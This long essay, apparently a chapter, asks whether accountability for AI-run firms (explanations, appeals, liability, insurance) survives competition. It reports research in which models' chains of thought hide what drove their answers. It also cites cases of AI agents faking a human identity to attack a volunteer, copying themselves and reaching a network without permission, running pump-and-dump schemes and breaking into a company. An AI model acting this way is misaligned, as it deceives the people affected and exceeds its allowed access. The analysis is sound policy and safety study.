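AI can make replies and appeals even cheaper, because a language model can draft a letter of reasons or reread a file with new evidence attached. Suppose this cuts the cost of a reply from $30 to $1 and of an appeal from $80 to $5. The insurer's 200 replies and 100 appeals a day would then cost $700 in all, or seven cents per claim, and it is very unlikely to lose its market over such a small expense.

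Competition threatens the effect of these standards more than their formal existence. When a household wins its appeal, the insurer has to pay the claim, which costs far more than handling the appeal did. An insurer that closed its appeals desk would save little and attract attention. It would save much more by keeping the desk but rarely reversing a decision. Insurers have a similar incentive when they explain a denial, because a true explanation may give the household grounds to sue, while a merely plausible one may persuade it to give up.

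### Reasons that did not drive the decision

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. This text, called a chain of thought, can serve as the record of grounds that answerability requires only if it is faithful, meaning it mentions what influenced the answer. To test this, researchers add a hint to a question, such as a remark that an expert favors answer C. If the hint makes the model switch to C, a faithful chain of thought would mention the hint.

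In tests described in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged hints in its prompts about 25% of the time and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. One prompt gave a model a trigonometry problem and the hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote what looked like a calculation, but an analysis of its internal workings showed that it had started from 4 and picked an intermediate value, 0.8, that would lead there. Insurance claims software could likewise write a careful explanation citing a policy exclusion when it had refused the claim for another reason.

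Those two models are old, and later results vary more. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 models that anyone can download and found rates from 39.7% to 89.9%. A newer DeepSeek model did best, so low rates are not inevitable. But the exact figures depend on the grading method. Three methods applied to the same cases gave results up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

Young also found, by counting keywords, that about 87.5% of the chains of thought acknowledged the hint, but only about 28.6% of the final answers did. This gap matters more for a refused household, because an insurer that files the chain of thought and mails the final answer may have a better explanation in its records than the one it sends out. Requiring insurers to keep the full text and hand it over on request would cost very little.

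*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites research in which models' reasoning tended to be faithful when they needed it to do the task. The reasoning on a claim with forty conflicting documents might therefore be a more reliable record than the reasoning on a simple claim. But most claims are simple, and the same paper cites work in which models kept writing long after they had settled on an answer.

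The experiments closest to an insurer's work concern loans, hiring and university admissions. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) changed one attribute of an application at a time and compared the decisions. Claude Sonnet 4 approved loans 3.7 percentage points more often when a sentence in the application said the applicant belonged to a minority religion. It cited religion as a reason in only 12.4% of the cases where this changed the decision. For one pair of applications with identical finances, it called the debt-to-income ratio an insurmountable problem in one and said good credit outweighed it in the other. The rejected applicant could have paid off debt in response and never learned what had changed the decision.

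An effect of 3.7 points leaves most decisions unchanged. People also often give confident but wrong accounts of what influenced them, as the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson showed in 1977. One advantage of software is that a lender can have it decide the same application again with a different religion on the form, as often as the lender likes, while nobody can make a loan officer forget the first version.

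*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) automates the search for what caused a model's response. An AI investigator picks out an odd response, guesses at the cause, edits the prompt, and checks whether the behavior changes. One model misdescribed the range of a short computer function in 26 of 30 attempts. The function's parameter names, "max" and "min", were the cause, since the error appeared in only one of 30 attempts after the investigator renamed them "a" and "b".

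A full investigation costs $1 to $2, and cheaper AI investigators can do it for less than a tenth of that. The insurer could investigate all 200 questions it receives in a day for at most $400. Karvonen and colleagues warn that many of the resulting explanations are probably incomplete or partly wrong, but the measured effect of each edit doesn't depend on the explanation. They also tried three tools that read a model's internal activity, and none helped an AI system predict which edits would change the behavior. For now, altering the claim and running it again looks like a better way to find out why the software refused it than using those tools.

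An insurer can afford to find out why its software refused a claim by submitting altered versions of that claim, but an invented reason costs only a few cents, and the household can't tell the difference. The tests might also show that the software penalizes a postcode, which the insurer may prefer not to know. Few insurers would pay for the tests unless a rule or a customer required them. A regulator could run them itself, at $1,000 for 500 refusals, if the law required insurers to let it submit altered claims to their software.

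### Who has to answer

An explanation from software might not count as an answer, even if it is perfectly faithful. Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, holds that an agent is accountable to a forum, such as a court, if the forum can request information from it, discuss that information with it, and sanction it. A chatbot can supply information and discuss it, however unreliably, so the disagreement is mostly about whether it can be sanctioned.

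In *No One to Blame*, Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026) compare being accountable to being a company director. Expertise alone does not make someone a director, because an institution has to give the role to someone who can perform it. The role of answering for a decision includes facing consequences, and AI systems cannot be punished or feel remorse. If that's right, making the software easier to understand would not make it answerable.

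Sparrow and Flenady (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, go further and argue that a machine cannot give a reason. Following the philosopher Robert Brandom, they treat a claim as a commitment that the speaker must be ready to defend. They argue that only someone who can bear responsibility can make such a commitment, and that machines cannot bear responsibility. They compare the machine to Brandom's parrot, which has learned to squawk "That is red!" whenever it sees something red. The squawk is useful evidence, like the reading on a thermometer, but the parrot has not asserted anything. On their view, a machine's output becomes a reason only when a person vouches for it.

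Competition would threaten this standard less than one might expect. Sparrow and Flenady don't require the person who vouches for a machine to understand every step it takes. It can be enough that this person has observed the machine's record of reliability and that others have grounds to trust their judgment. For about $500, one actuary who studied 100 decisions a day could vouch for software that made 10,000. The risk is that the insurer saves the $500 and gives the title to someone who can't test the software, and who then becomes what Elish calls a moral crumple zone.

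The rival view is that an organization can answer through its AI, much as it already answers through a clerk who signs a letter. In *Proxy Responsibility*, Garcia-Godinez (2026) explains that when a company authorizes a proxy to act on its behalf, the company is the author of what the proxy does within the powers it received. But the company and the proxy both have to be agents capable of acting intentionally, and it is doubtful whether today's software qualifies. If it doesn't, the company is using the software as an instrument, much like a printed form, and the company still has to answer.

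A Canadian tribunal reached a similar result in 2024. Air Canada's chatbot had wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after his trip. The airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and held the airline responsible for everything on its website, without needing a theory of machine agency or a person who had vouched for the chatbot.

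This view requires almost no staff, so competition is unlikely to eliminate it. But it gives companies an incentive to define their software's powers narrowly while using the software broadly. An insurer might authorize its software to refuse claims "only on valid grounds" and then deny responsibility for every invalid refusal. Cases that nobody could control or predict are harder. *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* describes these as real gaps in responsibility, not just failures to find the responsible person, though a new law can fill them by specifying who must answer.

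Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, thinks that when AI systems cause harm, too many people are answerable, not too few. Under his version of strict moral answerability, people must answer for any harm they caused and had a duty to guard against. A truck driver who hits a child through sheer bad luck still owes the parents an explanation. When a self-driving truck does the same, its engineers, testers and users may all owe one. Each can then point to the others, and a company that wants to save money has no reason to stop them. Naming one party in advance who must answer would solve much of this problem.

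Answerability also works better when an answer does not lead straight to punishment. Baum and colleagues argue that the person in charge owes justifying reasons first and can be blamed only if those reasons fail. A claims director who expects an honest explanation to end her career will probably send a vague one.

Both views assume that someone responsible can be found. Nguyen and colleagues point to research on organizations that benefit from unclear responsibility and so preserve it. They also examined a case in which an instance of OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, used a made-up human identity to attack a volunteer who had rejected its code. Nobody could identify the agent's operator. In *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, Fagan (2026) describes how such anonymity could spread through competition. If nobody can trace the owner of an automated tax-filing service, its income may go untaxed,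 so it can charge less than traceable services and gradually displace them. Customers who care only about price would not object until something went wrong. Fagan proposes bounties for people who take control of ownerless systems, which would at least give those systems an owner who could be questioned.

### What European and British lawmakers loosened first

Data protection law is a useful test because it limits automated decisions and gives people rights after a decision is made. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. It makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorized by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. A firm that relies on the contract or consent exception must still let people obtain human intervention,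 give their point of view and contest the decision. Article 15 adds a right to meaningful information about the logic involved.

The EU's Court of Justice has interpreted these rights broadly. In 2023 it ruled on SCHUFA, a German credit agency whose score had led a bank to refuse a loan. The agency argued that the bank had made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the bank could have said it didn't know how the score worked, and the agency could have said it hadn't refused anyone.

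In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile operator had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month, and the court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Giving her a complex formula would not be enough, but telling her how far different data would have changed the result might be. Karvonen and colleagues obtain this kind of answer by editing prompts. A fluent letter giving untested reasons would probably fall short.

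The European Commission's Digital Omnibus, the package that delayed the AI Act's oversight duties, also included a proposal to loosen Article 22. The campaign group EDRi (2026) objected that the change would move the article away from being a prohibition with limited exceptions. The proposal would also have let firms treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. It kept the rights to human intervention and to contest a decision. According to Agence Europe's *Cyprus Presidency of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR*, the Commission justified the broader use of personal data by citing "the urgency of restoring Europe's competitiveness".

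Member states resisted part of this. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) found that an early compromise appeared to drop the change to the article's structure. The Council of the EU's April note, *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), confirms that the compromise kept the prohibition and its limited exceptions. The compromise loosened only the test for contracts, so that an automated decision could count as necessary even if other ways of deciding existed. Negotiators reached a provisional deal on the AI half of the package on May 7, according to Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026). Fourteen governments' comments on the data half were still circulating on June 19, as the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital rules)* (2026) reports.

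Britain went further with its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which replaced the general prohibition with permission to automate significant decisions on almost any lawful basis. Strict limits remain for sensitive data, such as data about health or religion. For other significant decisions, firms must tell people about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention, and contest the outcome. These rules apply when no human was meaningfully involved in the decision, and ministers can define meaningful involvement more closely.

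The British government expected the bill to add £10 billion to the economy over ten years. That figure covered the whole bill, including digital identity services and a map of underground pipes, so it shows little about the value of automated decisions. The Act also requires the data protection regulator to consider innovation and competition. Britain also had a competitive reason to limit the changes, because British firms benefit from an EU ruling that lets personal data flow freely to countries with adequate protection.

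In both places, lawmakers who wanted more competitive economies loosened the limit on automating decisions and kept the rights that apply afterwards. This fits the burden each rule imposes, since a prohibition affects every decision while a right to human intervention adds no work until someone uses it. But two reforms that started from the same regulation are limited evidence. Lawmakers may also have kept these rights because so few people exercise them that businesses saw no need to object.

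### How often people appeal

In American health insurance, for example, people rarely use their right to appeal. The research group KFF found that insurers on the federal marketplace, HealthCare.gov, denied 19% of claims from doctors and hospitals in their networks in 2023. Patients appealed fewer than 1% of the denials. The insurers reversed 44% of the appealed denials, so fewer than one denial in 200 was overturned on appeal.

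Appeals were more common in Medicare Advantage, the private version of the government's health insurance for older people. KFF found that in 2023 these insurers fully or partly denied 3.2 million requests to approve treatment in advance. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.7% of the denials and at least partly won 81.7% of those appeals. People with strong cases are more likely to appeal and often add missing documents, so this success rate can't be used as the share of all denials that were wrong. Still, it suggests that many people with good cases never appealed.

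Some patients didn't appeal denied claims because they didn't know they could. In a 2023 KFF survey, only 40% of insured adults knew they had a legal right to appeal to a government agency or an independent medical expert. Other patients were ill, or the bill was too small to be worth the effort. Insurers can anticipate that many patients won't appeal. ProPublica reported in 2023 that when Cigna considered adding a test to a list of procedures for rapid denial, it estimated that 5% of patients would appeal. Cigna disputed the report's account of its review system.

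Under the break-even rule, appeals put little pressure on a firm to keep human review. Suppose all the home insurer's errors are wrongful refusals of $1,000 claims, and human review would prevent one error per 100 claims. If 1% of wrongly refused households appeal and half of those win, the insurer bears 0.5% of the loss. Review then saves the insurer five cents per claim but costs $5 per claim. If households appealed and won at the Medicare Advantage rates, review would save about 96 cents per claim. Appeals alone would make review profitable only if more than half of wrongly refused households appealed and won.

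Handling appeals honestly can also put a company at a disadvantage. If one insurer reverses every wrongful refusal and its rival reverses none, the honest insurer pays more claims and has to charge higher premiums. Customers choose an insurer long before they need to appeal, so they seldom know how it handles appeals. Publishing appeal results would help somewhat. Starting in 2026, a federal rule requires Medicare Advantage insurers, among others, to publish every year how often they approve treatment after an appeal. But an insurer could look good either by making few mistakes or by discouraging appeals, so the figures need to include how many people appealed.

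### Making rare appeals count

A class action lets a few people sue on behalf of everyone a firm has treated the same way. In 2023, families of Medicare Advantage patients sued UnitedHealth over nH Predict, a program that estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving the hospital. They alleged that only about 0.2% of patients appealed denials based on the program, but that insurers reversed more than 90% of the denials that were appealed. UnitedHealth replied that the program does not make coverage decisions. In 2025, a federal judge let the breach-of-contract claims go forward. If such a suit succeeds, the damages can reflect the harm to people who never appealed. But many American companies have customers sign away the right to join a class action.

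An ombudsman can make complaints more expensive for firms. Britain's Financial Ombudsman Service is free for consumers, and its decision binds the firm if the consumer accepts it. In 2025 it charged firms £650 (about $850) for most cases, even those the firm won. Suppose the insurer had to pay this fee on top of the $1,000 claim whenever a wrongly refused household pursued its complaint. Review would then become profitable once 27% of wrongly refused households did so, instead of 50%. The fee also gives the insurer a reason to settle small complaints early, including some it could have won.

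Automatic review doesn't depend on the household's persistence. If a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds its own denial on appeal, it must send the case to an independent reviewer without waiting for the patient to ask. This helps only patients who made the first appeal. A regulator could also have outsiders check a random sample of unchallenged refusals.

When an appeal exposes an error, an AI-run organization could correct every decision the error affected, which a human-directed one can't easily do. Suppose an insurer's software misreads a clause and wrongly refuses 400 households $1,000 each. If four appeal and two win, the insurer would normally pay $2,000. If a rule made it correct the software and rerun every similar claim, it would pay $400,000, plus $2,500 to rerun 50,000 old refusals at five cents each. British financial firms already have to look for the root causes of complaints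 and consider whether other customers have suffered from them. When people made every decision separately, that meant reopening files by hand.

Appealing may also become easier for households. Since 2024, services such as Claimable, Counterforce Health and Fight Health Insurance have used AI to write appeals against American health insurers. If AI could find the relevant clause, attach the evidence and meet the deadline, many more people would appeal. The home insurer might then receive 2,000 appeals a day instead of 100. Handling them with human staff would cost $160,000 a day, more than three times as much as reviewing every claim in the first place, so the insurer would have a strong reason to make fewer mistakes.

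The insurer would have an equally strong reason to let AI judge the appeals, at $5 each or $10,000 a day. This can work well when the software lacked a fact, because new evidence such as a plumber's report may change its decision. It works badly when the software misunderstands the policy, since the same system will probably misunderstand it again. If half the wrongful refusals came from such misunderstandings, the insurer would never bear more than half the loss, even if every wrongly refused household appealed. Reviewers at $5 per claim would then still cost the insurer more than they saved it.

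The earlier decision can also influence the new one. One type of hint in Young's experiments suggested that the model had already given a certain answer. When such hints changed the models' answers, their reasoning acknowledged this only 35.5% of the time, the lowest rate for any type of hint. An AI system that sees its own refusal in the file might therefore repeat it and give the household new reasons. Removing the first decision from the file is an easy precaution. Using a system from another developer might also remove some of the shared blind spots. A regulator could test the process by submitting appeals against refusals it knows to be wrong and counting how many succeed.

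Insurers will probably resist a large increase in appeals. Some appeals written by AI will be hopeless or contain invented facts, which would give insurers a fair reason to ask for fees, identity checks and shorter deadlines. These would also deter people who write their own letters. A deposit refunded to anyone with a reasonable case would discourage hopeless appeals and be less of a burden on other people, though a household that has just paid for a new floor may not have the money.

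## What happens to outcome accountability under competition

An insurer that has to pay for its wrongful refusals can still decide claims with human adjusters, software, or both. If an AI-run insurer makes fewer mistakes than its rivals, it pays less for them and can charge its customers less. Requiring human approval of every decision slows a firm down, and handling appeals honestly puts it at a disadvantage against rivals that ignore complaints. Outcome accountability instead favors the firm that prevents harm at the lowest cost, so it looks like the standard most compatible with competition.

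Firms would still rather not pay, so the standard's survival depends on how easily they can escape it.

### How liability can reverse selection

Liability, the legal duty to pay for harm, raises the borne share. At a borne share of 25%, a rival that drops the $5 human reviews can charge $2.50 less per claim than the careful insurer. At 50%, neither has an advantage, and at 100%, the rival has to charge $5 more. In the Price equation, the covariance between growth and care changes from negative to positive as the borne share rises past 50%.

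Selection may then favor careful firms, but slowly. If careful firms started with a tenth of the market and grew by 10% a year while careless firms grew by 5%, the careful firms would need about 47 years to reach half. Imitation would be much quicker, since a manager who sees rivals paying large damages can restore a check within days.

A firm can be careful without being directed by humans. If an AI-run rival found an automatic check that prevented the same errors for 50 cents a claim, it could charge $4.50 less than the insurer with human reviewers, whatever share of the cost of errors insurers had to bear.

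Accountability for outcomes also depends on the form of liability. Under strict liability, a firm pays for the harm it causes even if it took every reasonable precaution. Under negligence, it pays only if it took less care than the law requires. Strict liability therefore lets the firm choose its methods, while a court applying negligence has to examine them. Hawthorne's *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue* asks whether negligence suits AI agents at all if reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk that they harm outsiders. Under negligence, the victims would bear any harm that occurred despite reasonable care.

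### Harm that firms never pay for

Several gaps in enforcement can combine to leave the insurer bearing only a small share of the loss it causes. Suppose households notice 60% of wrongful refusals, can prove half of those, and collect 80% of what the courts award them. The insurer then bears only 24% of the loss, and dropping human review is profitable again.

AI agents make proof harder because a victim may not know whom to sue. *How to Count AIs* describes a hypothetical case in which a person lets an AI agent speed up a home internet connection. The agent starts 17 copies of itself and consults other developers' agents and an outside network service. Three months later, the FBI reports that the household has been using a defense contractor's network without permission. Some of the agents no longer exist, the others say they followed instructions, and nobody recognizes the agent that approved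 the change. Anyone who builds or uses such agents has some interest in keeping the agents' actions hard to trace.

Courts can make up for undetected harm by awarding higher damages for the harm that is detected. If a firm pays in only one case out of four, damages of four times the loss make it pay, on average, for all the harm it causes. Punitive damages sometimes have this effect, though courts usually award them to punish bad conduct, not to correct for low detection. In 2025, a Florida jury found Tesla one-third responsible for a fatal crash in which the driver was using its Autopilot system. The jury put the victims' losses at about $129 million but ordered Tesla alone to pay about $243 million.

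The crash had happened six years earlier, and such delays also lower the borne share. If a firm discounts future costs by 10% a year, a dollar due in six years costs it 56 cents today. If it also has a 10% chance of closing each year, the expected cost falls to 30 cents. Courts can add interest to offset the discounting, but they can't collect from a firm that has closed. A careless firm that grows by 15% a year also more than doubles in size before the first judgment.

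### The judgment-proof problem

Even with perfect courts, liability would only weakly deter a judgment-proof firm, one with too few assets to pay for the harm it causes. Shavell (1986) showed in *The Judgment Proof Problem* that such a firm treats any liability above its assets as equal to its assets.

Suppose a firm has $1 million in assets and a 1% chance each year of causing $100 million of harm. The expected harm is $1 million a year. But the firm can't pay more than it owns, so its expected payment is at most 1% of $1 million, or $10,000 a year. It therefore bears at most 1% of the expected harm, even if every victim sues and wins without delay.

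Low assets distort the firm's decisions about whether to be in the business and how careful to be. If the firm earns $200,000 a year before any accident, its owner expects to keep about $190,000, while society as a whole, including the owner, loses an average of $800,000 a year. A safeguard that cost $50,000 a year and halved the chance of an accident would prevent $500,000 of expected harm a year but save the firm only $5,000. A rival without the safeguard would be $45,000 a year better off, so competition would favor the rival.

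Shavell also found that negligence gives poorly funded firms a stronger reason to take care than strict liability does. Suppose a $7,000 safeguard halves the risk and legally counts as sufficient care. Under strict liability, the safeguard saves the firm $5,000, so the firm won't buy it. Under negligence, buying it frees the firm from all liability and saves $10,000, so the firm will. The firm wouldn't spend $50,000 under either rule. The choice between the rules is awkward for AI-run firms because strict liability leaves them free to choose their methods but works worst for firms with little money.

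AI-run firms may often own little money or property that a court could seize, because they can rent computing power and operate without buildings or staff. Andon Labs gave each of its 15 online businesses only $1,000. If one had been a separate company and had caused $100,000 of harm, that $1,000 would have covered at most 1% of the harm.

Owners can also create such companies on purpose, by moving risky work into small firms. The economists Al Ringleb and Steven Wiggins estimated in 1990 that efforts to avoid liability for long-term hazards had increased the number of small American corporations by about a fifth between 1967 and 1980. Those corporations needed human managers, which limited how many firms an owner could split a business into. AI managers would largely remove that limit.

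### Four remedies

A minimum capital rule requires firms to hold enough assets that they have something to lose if they cause harm. If the firm in the example had to hold $20 million, its expected payment would rise to $200,000. The $50,000 safeguard would then save it $100,000, so it would buy the safeguard even though it still couldn't pay for the worst accident. Shavell objects that such rules exclude firms indiscriminately. A chemical plant might have expected losses of $100,000 but a worst case of several million dollars. A $2 million minimum would exclude owners who could easily have paid the $100,000. Large established firms may support high minimums for this reason, while new firms will look for places without them. American states, including Delaware, have generally stopped requiring even token amounts.

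Compulsory insurance requires less money up front. A fair premium for $100 million of cover would be $1 million a year, equal to the expected harm. The firm that earned $200,000 would close, as it should, and a more profitable one would buy the safeguard because doing so would cut its premium by $500,000. Such a firm would never buy this cover voluntarily, since 99% of the premium would pay for harm that its victims would otherwise bear.

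Insurance improves care only if the insurer can see how careful the firm is. If it can't, the firm pays the same premium with or without the safeguard. The insured firm may then take less care than an uninsured one, which at least has its own $1 million at risk. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) confirms that insurance requirements tend to strengthen or weaken incentives to take care depending on what the insurer can observe.

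Competition among insurers could also weaken accountability. A firm that buys insurance only because the law requires it wants the cheapest policy with the fewest questions. If each such firm had an accident once a century on average, an insurer with ten of them as clients would average ten years between accidents, and could undercut stricter insurers in the meantime. When an accident came, the insurer might also be unable to pay the damages, so regulators would have to make insurers hold enough capital to cover claims.

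Owner liability lets victims collect from the people or companies that own the firm. Normally shareholders can lose only what they invested. Courts sometimes "pierce the corporate veil" and hold them personally liable, but they can be reluctant to do so. In 1966, New York's highest court heard a case about a man who had divided his taxi business into ten companies, each with two cabs and the minimum insurance of $10,000 per cab. A pedestrian severely injured by one of the cabs tried to collect from the owner personally. The court held that the small amount of insurance was not enough to make the owner liable.

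Shavell expects owner liability to reduce risk if the owners have assets and can influence the firm. A parent company usually meets both conditions, but someone with 50 shares in a pension account has little influence over the firm. Unlimited liability for all shareholders would scare off investors, and firms in places without it could raise money more cheaply. Making only controlling owners liable would deter less investment, but some owners would respond by selling risky businesses to people with no assets.

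Strict liability for developers falls on companies that usually have much more money than the firms they supply. A developer that supplied 1,000 firms like the one in the example would be liable for expected harm of $1 billion a year, and a safeguard that halved the risk would save it $500 million. Each firm, deciding alone, would pay no more than $5,000 for the same safeguard.

Developers would pass the expected cost on to their customers. Unless they could tell careful customers from careless ones, both would pay the same price, and the careful ones would subsidize the others. Customers would also have a reason to switch to developers that courts couldn't reach, whose models would be cheaper. A developer that let anyone download its model couldn't monitor how people used it or charge riskier users more.

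### Corporations that AI systems run

*How to Count AIs* (March 2026) proposes a legal form that would make AI actions traceable, an "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, that humans would own and AI systems would run. The owners would have to appear in a public record. The managing AI would hold a secure digital key and could give other agents limited powers, such as permission to spend up to $100. Every valid action would carry a certificate linking it to the A-corp and so to its owners.

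Anything an agent did with a valid certificate would also count as the A-corp's own act, even if the agent had misused its powers. An insurer organized this way couldn't authorize its software to refuse claims "only on valid grounds" and then deny responsibility when the software refused them on invalid ones.

The proposal also has a more ambitious aim: to let the law influence AI agents directly. An agent needs money and computing power for almost any goal, and an A-corp that caused harm could lose both. Its AI managers would therefore take precautions even if they cared nothing about the law. They would also share power only with agents whose goals they trusted. If they chose badly, those agents would spend the A-corp's money on their own goals, and the A-corp would fail. The surviving A-corps would be those that consistently pursued a single set of goals.

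An A-corp can act consistently and still break the law, however. Selection favors A-corps that keep their resources, and breaking the law can be a good way to do that. Suppose an A-corp with $100,000 can earn an extra $5,000 a month by misleading its customers, and each month there is a 2% chance that a court finds out and takes everything. The expected loss is $2,000 a month, so cheating is profitable. It would stop being profitable if the chance of losing everything reached 5% a month.

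More wealth would discourage cheating, because an A-corp with $1 million would stand to lose an average of $20,000 a month for the same $5,000 gain. But its owner could keep it from getting that rich by withdrawing the profits. The A-corp would last 50 months on average and bring in $250,000 from cheating before the court took its $100,000, and the owner could then start another. Among the A-corps that cheated, those best at hiding it would last longest. *How to Count AIs* cites an experiment in which AI trading agents, without being asked, developed "pump-and-dump" schemes, in which traders inflate a stock's price before selling it.

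The proposal partly addresses this. It recommends that courts aggressively pierce the corporate veil when an A-corp has too little capital. The cost of registering and funding each A-corp would also discourage owners from creating thousands of them. Limited liability would be the default, partly to encourage adoption, but the proposal allows for unlimited liability if experience shows it is needed. The legal scholar Lynn LoPucki is more pessimistic and has argued for a ban on businesses run by algorithms, on the grounds that they would be useful mostly for crime.

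A-corps would raise the borne share by making harm much easier to attribute. But lawful A-corps would outcompete unlawful ones only if courts caught enough offenders and collected enough money from them. A-corps would therefore need minimum capital or compulsory insurance as much as any other small company. They also wouldn't restore control. The public record would name a human owner, but tracing requires a person who understands what the system can do, and the owner might understand nothing about it.

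### What the law makes firms pay for

The European Union is extending strict liability to software. Its new Product Liability Directive applies to products that reach the market after December 9, 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) explains that a company that develops an AI agent, or sells one under its own brand, counts as the manufacturer. If a defect in the agent injures people, harms their mental health or destroys their private data, the company must pay even if it was not at fault, and it can't exclude this liability by contract.

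Victims still have to show that the product was defective, which can be hard with complex software. The directive therefore lets courts order companies to disclose evidence and, in difficult cases, presume that there was a defect or that it caused the harm.

Purely financial losses fall outside the directive. On October 13, 2026, JPMorgan Chase warned that customers who give their login details to an AI agent would bear any resulting losses themselves, ActuIA reports. The household with the refused $20,000 claim couldn't use the directive either. Much of what AI-run firms do is office work, where mistakes usually cost people money rather than injure them, so the law leaves a large gap where these firms are most likely to grow.

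A second law, the AI Liability Directive, would have made it easier to win fault-based claims, including some for financial losses. The European Commission proposed it in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025 in an effort to simplify EU law and make Europe more competitive. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that the European Parliament split over the issue in October 2026. Socialists and Greens wanted new liability rules, while the center-right lawmaker Arba Kokalari argued that the AI Act was enough. The withdrawal fits Kulveit and colleagues' prediction that competition weakens protective rules, although the stricter of the two liability laws survived.

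*Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the White House prefers lawsuits to new rules as a way to keep AI safe. Outcome accountability therefore has support even in a government that dislikes regulation. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that senators from both parties want civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced AI. But Stanciuc also reports that experts think existing American law may not cover agents that act against their instructions. If so, the standard would formally survive, but many victims would receive nothing.

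Some developers may welcome liability. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own, after OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face. Large developers could gain from such a framework if they can afford the damages or the insurance and smaller rivals can't.

Courts have so far been fairly strict with companies over what their AI systems tell people. A Canadian tribunal held Air Canada to its chatbot's promise, and in June 2026 a German court held Google liable for its AI search summaries. Schneier (2026) notes in *AI and Liability* that the German court rejected the defense that users could check the answers themselves. Both cases were relatively easy because the words appeared on the company's own website and the company could pay.

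Suppliers may have to pay too. In 2024, a federal judge in California let a job applicant pursue discrimination claims against Workday, whose software screens candidates, on the theory that it had acted as the employers' agent. There is less law on AI agents that buy things or move money. PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026) called the question of who pays when such agents harm consumers "wide open".

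### What insurers will cover

Compulsory insurance works only if insurers are willing to sell it, and some are withdrawing. For years, ordinary business policies covered harm involving AI because they didn't mention it. In January 2026, Verisk's Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy forms for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. Lyons (2026) explains in *Arising Out of AI?* that the broadest exclusion removes general liability cover for injury and damage "arising out of" generative AI, and expects disputes over what that phrase includes. For example, if an AI agent planned a warehouse's deliveries and a truck then hit a visitor, lawyers could argue for years over whether the injury arose out of the AI's planning.

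An insurance lawyer says in *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) that insurers are increasingly asking state regulators for permission to use these exclusions. Erin Kenneally, whose company aims to help insurers price AI risk, says that insurers are removing AI cover from policies faster than they are adding it. She also says in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover* (Hinton, 2026) that many businesses have lost cover even though they never bought a policy specifically for AI. She has a commercial interest in the problem, but the new forms and filings support the general trend she describes.

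Insurers worry most about harm that hits many clients at once. Lyons gives the example of a badly adjusted AI camera that approves a whole production run of defective goods, causing thousands of identical claims. Suppose an insurer has 1,000 clients, each with a 1% chance per year of a $1 million loss. If the losses are independent, the insurer will pay for about ten a year and very rarely for more than 20. If all the clients use the same model, and it can only fail for all of them together, the insurer has a 99% chance each year of paying nothing and a 1% chance of paying $1 billion. The average cost is $10 million a year either way, but only a very large insurer could survive a $1 billion loss.

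An insurance exclusion doesn't cancel the firm's liability. A rich firm that loses its cover has more of its own money at risk, so it may become more careful. A firm with $1 million in assets that could cause $100 million of harm has little more to lose than before, but its victims can no longer turn to the insurer, the only party that could have paid for their losses.

Cyber insurers have been more accommodating. Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026) found that most were clarifying how their policies apply to AI, not adding exclusions. Some were discussing exclusions for losses when one model fails at many companies, and others might not count it as a cyber loss when an agent works as designed but makes a costly decision. Armilla AI, Munich Re and AXA XL sell cover for specific AI risks, such as false output or a model that performs worse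 than promised. These risks are hard to price because there have been few claims. Catalini and colleagues expect that being able to insure AI's results will become valuable.

Insurers cannot offer careful firms lower premiums until they know what counts as careful. Until then, a firm that invests in safety may pay nearly the same premium as one that doesn't, and insurance will have little effect on which of them grows.

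### Whether liability brings human control back

If AI-run firms had to pay for their mistakes, their owners and insurers would want to keep losses low. They might insist on human oversight, but only if it reduced losses more cheaply than the alternatives.

Shavell's analysis suggests that insurers would reward precautions they can easily check. An insurer can confirm that a firm has installed a safety device much more easily than it can observe how people behave every day. It can therefore offer a discount for an automatic spending limit or a program that blocks dangerous commands, and check the logs to confirm that they are running, but it can't easily tell whether a reviewer reads the files. AI-run firms may even become easier to insure than human-directed ones, because their software can record every action.

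An insurer that saw the results of Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands would give a larger discount for the automatic check than for human approval. One new insurance product already works this way. Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026) reports that Harbor, a San Francisco startup, wants to monitor every AI agent a company runs, block bad actions before they happen, and cover the remaining risk with its own money. Only software could check every action, so Harbor's clients would get more oversight, though not necessarily from humans.

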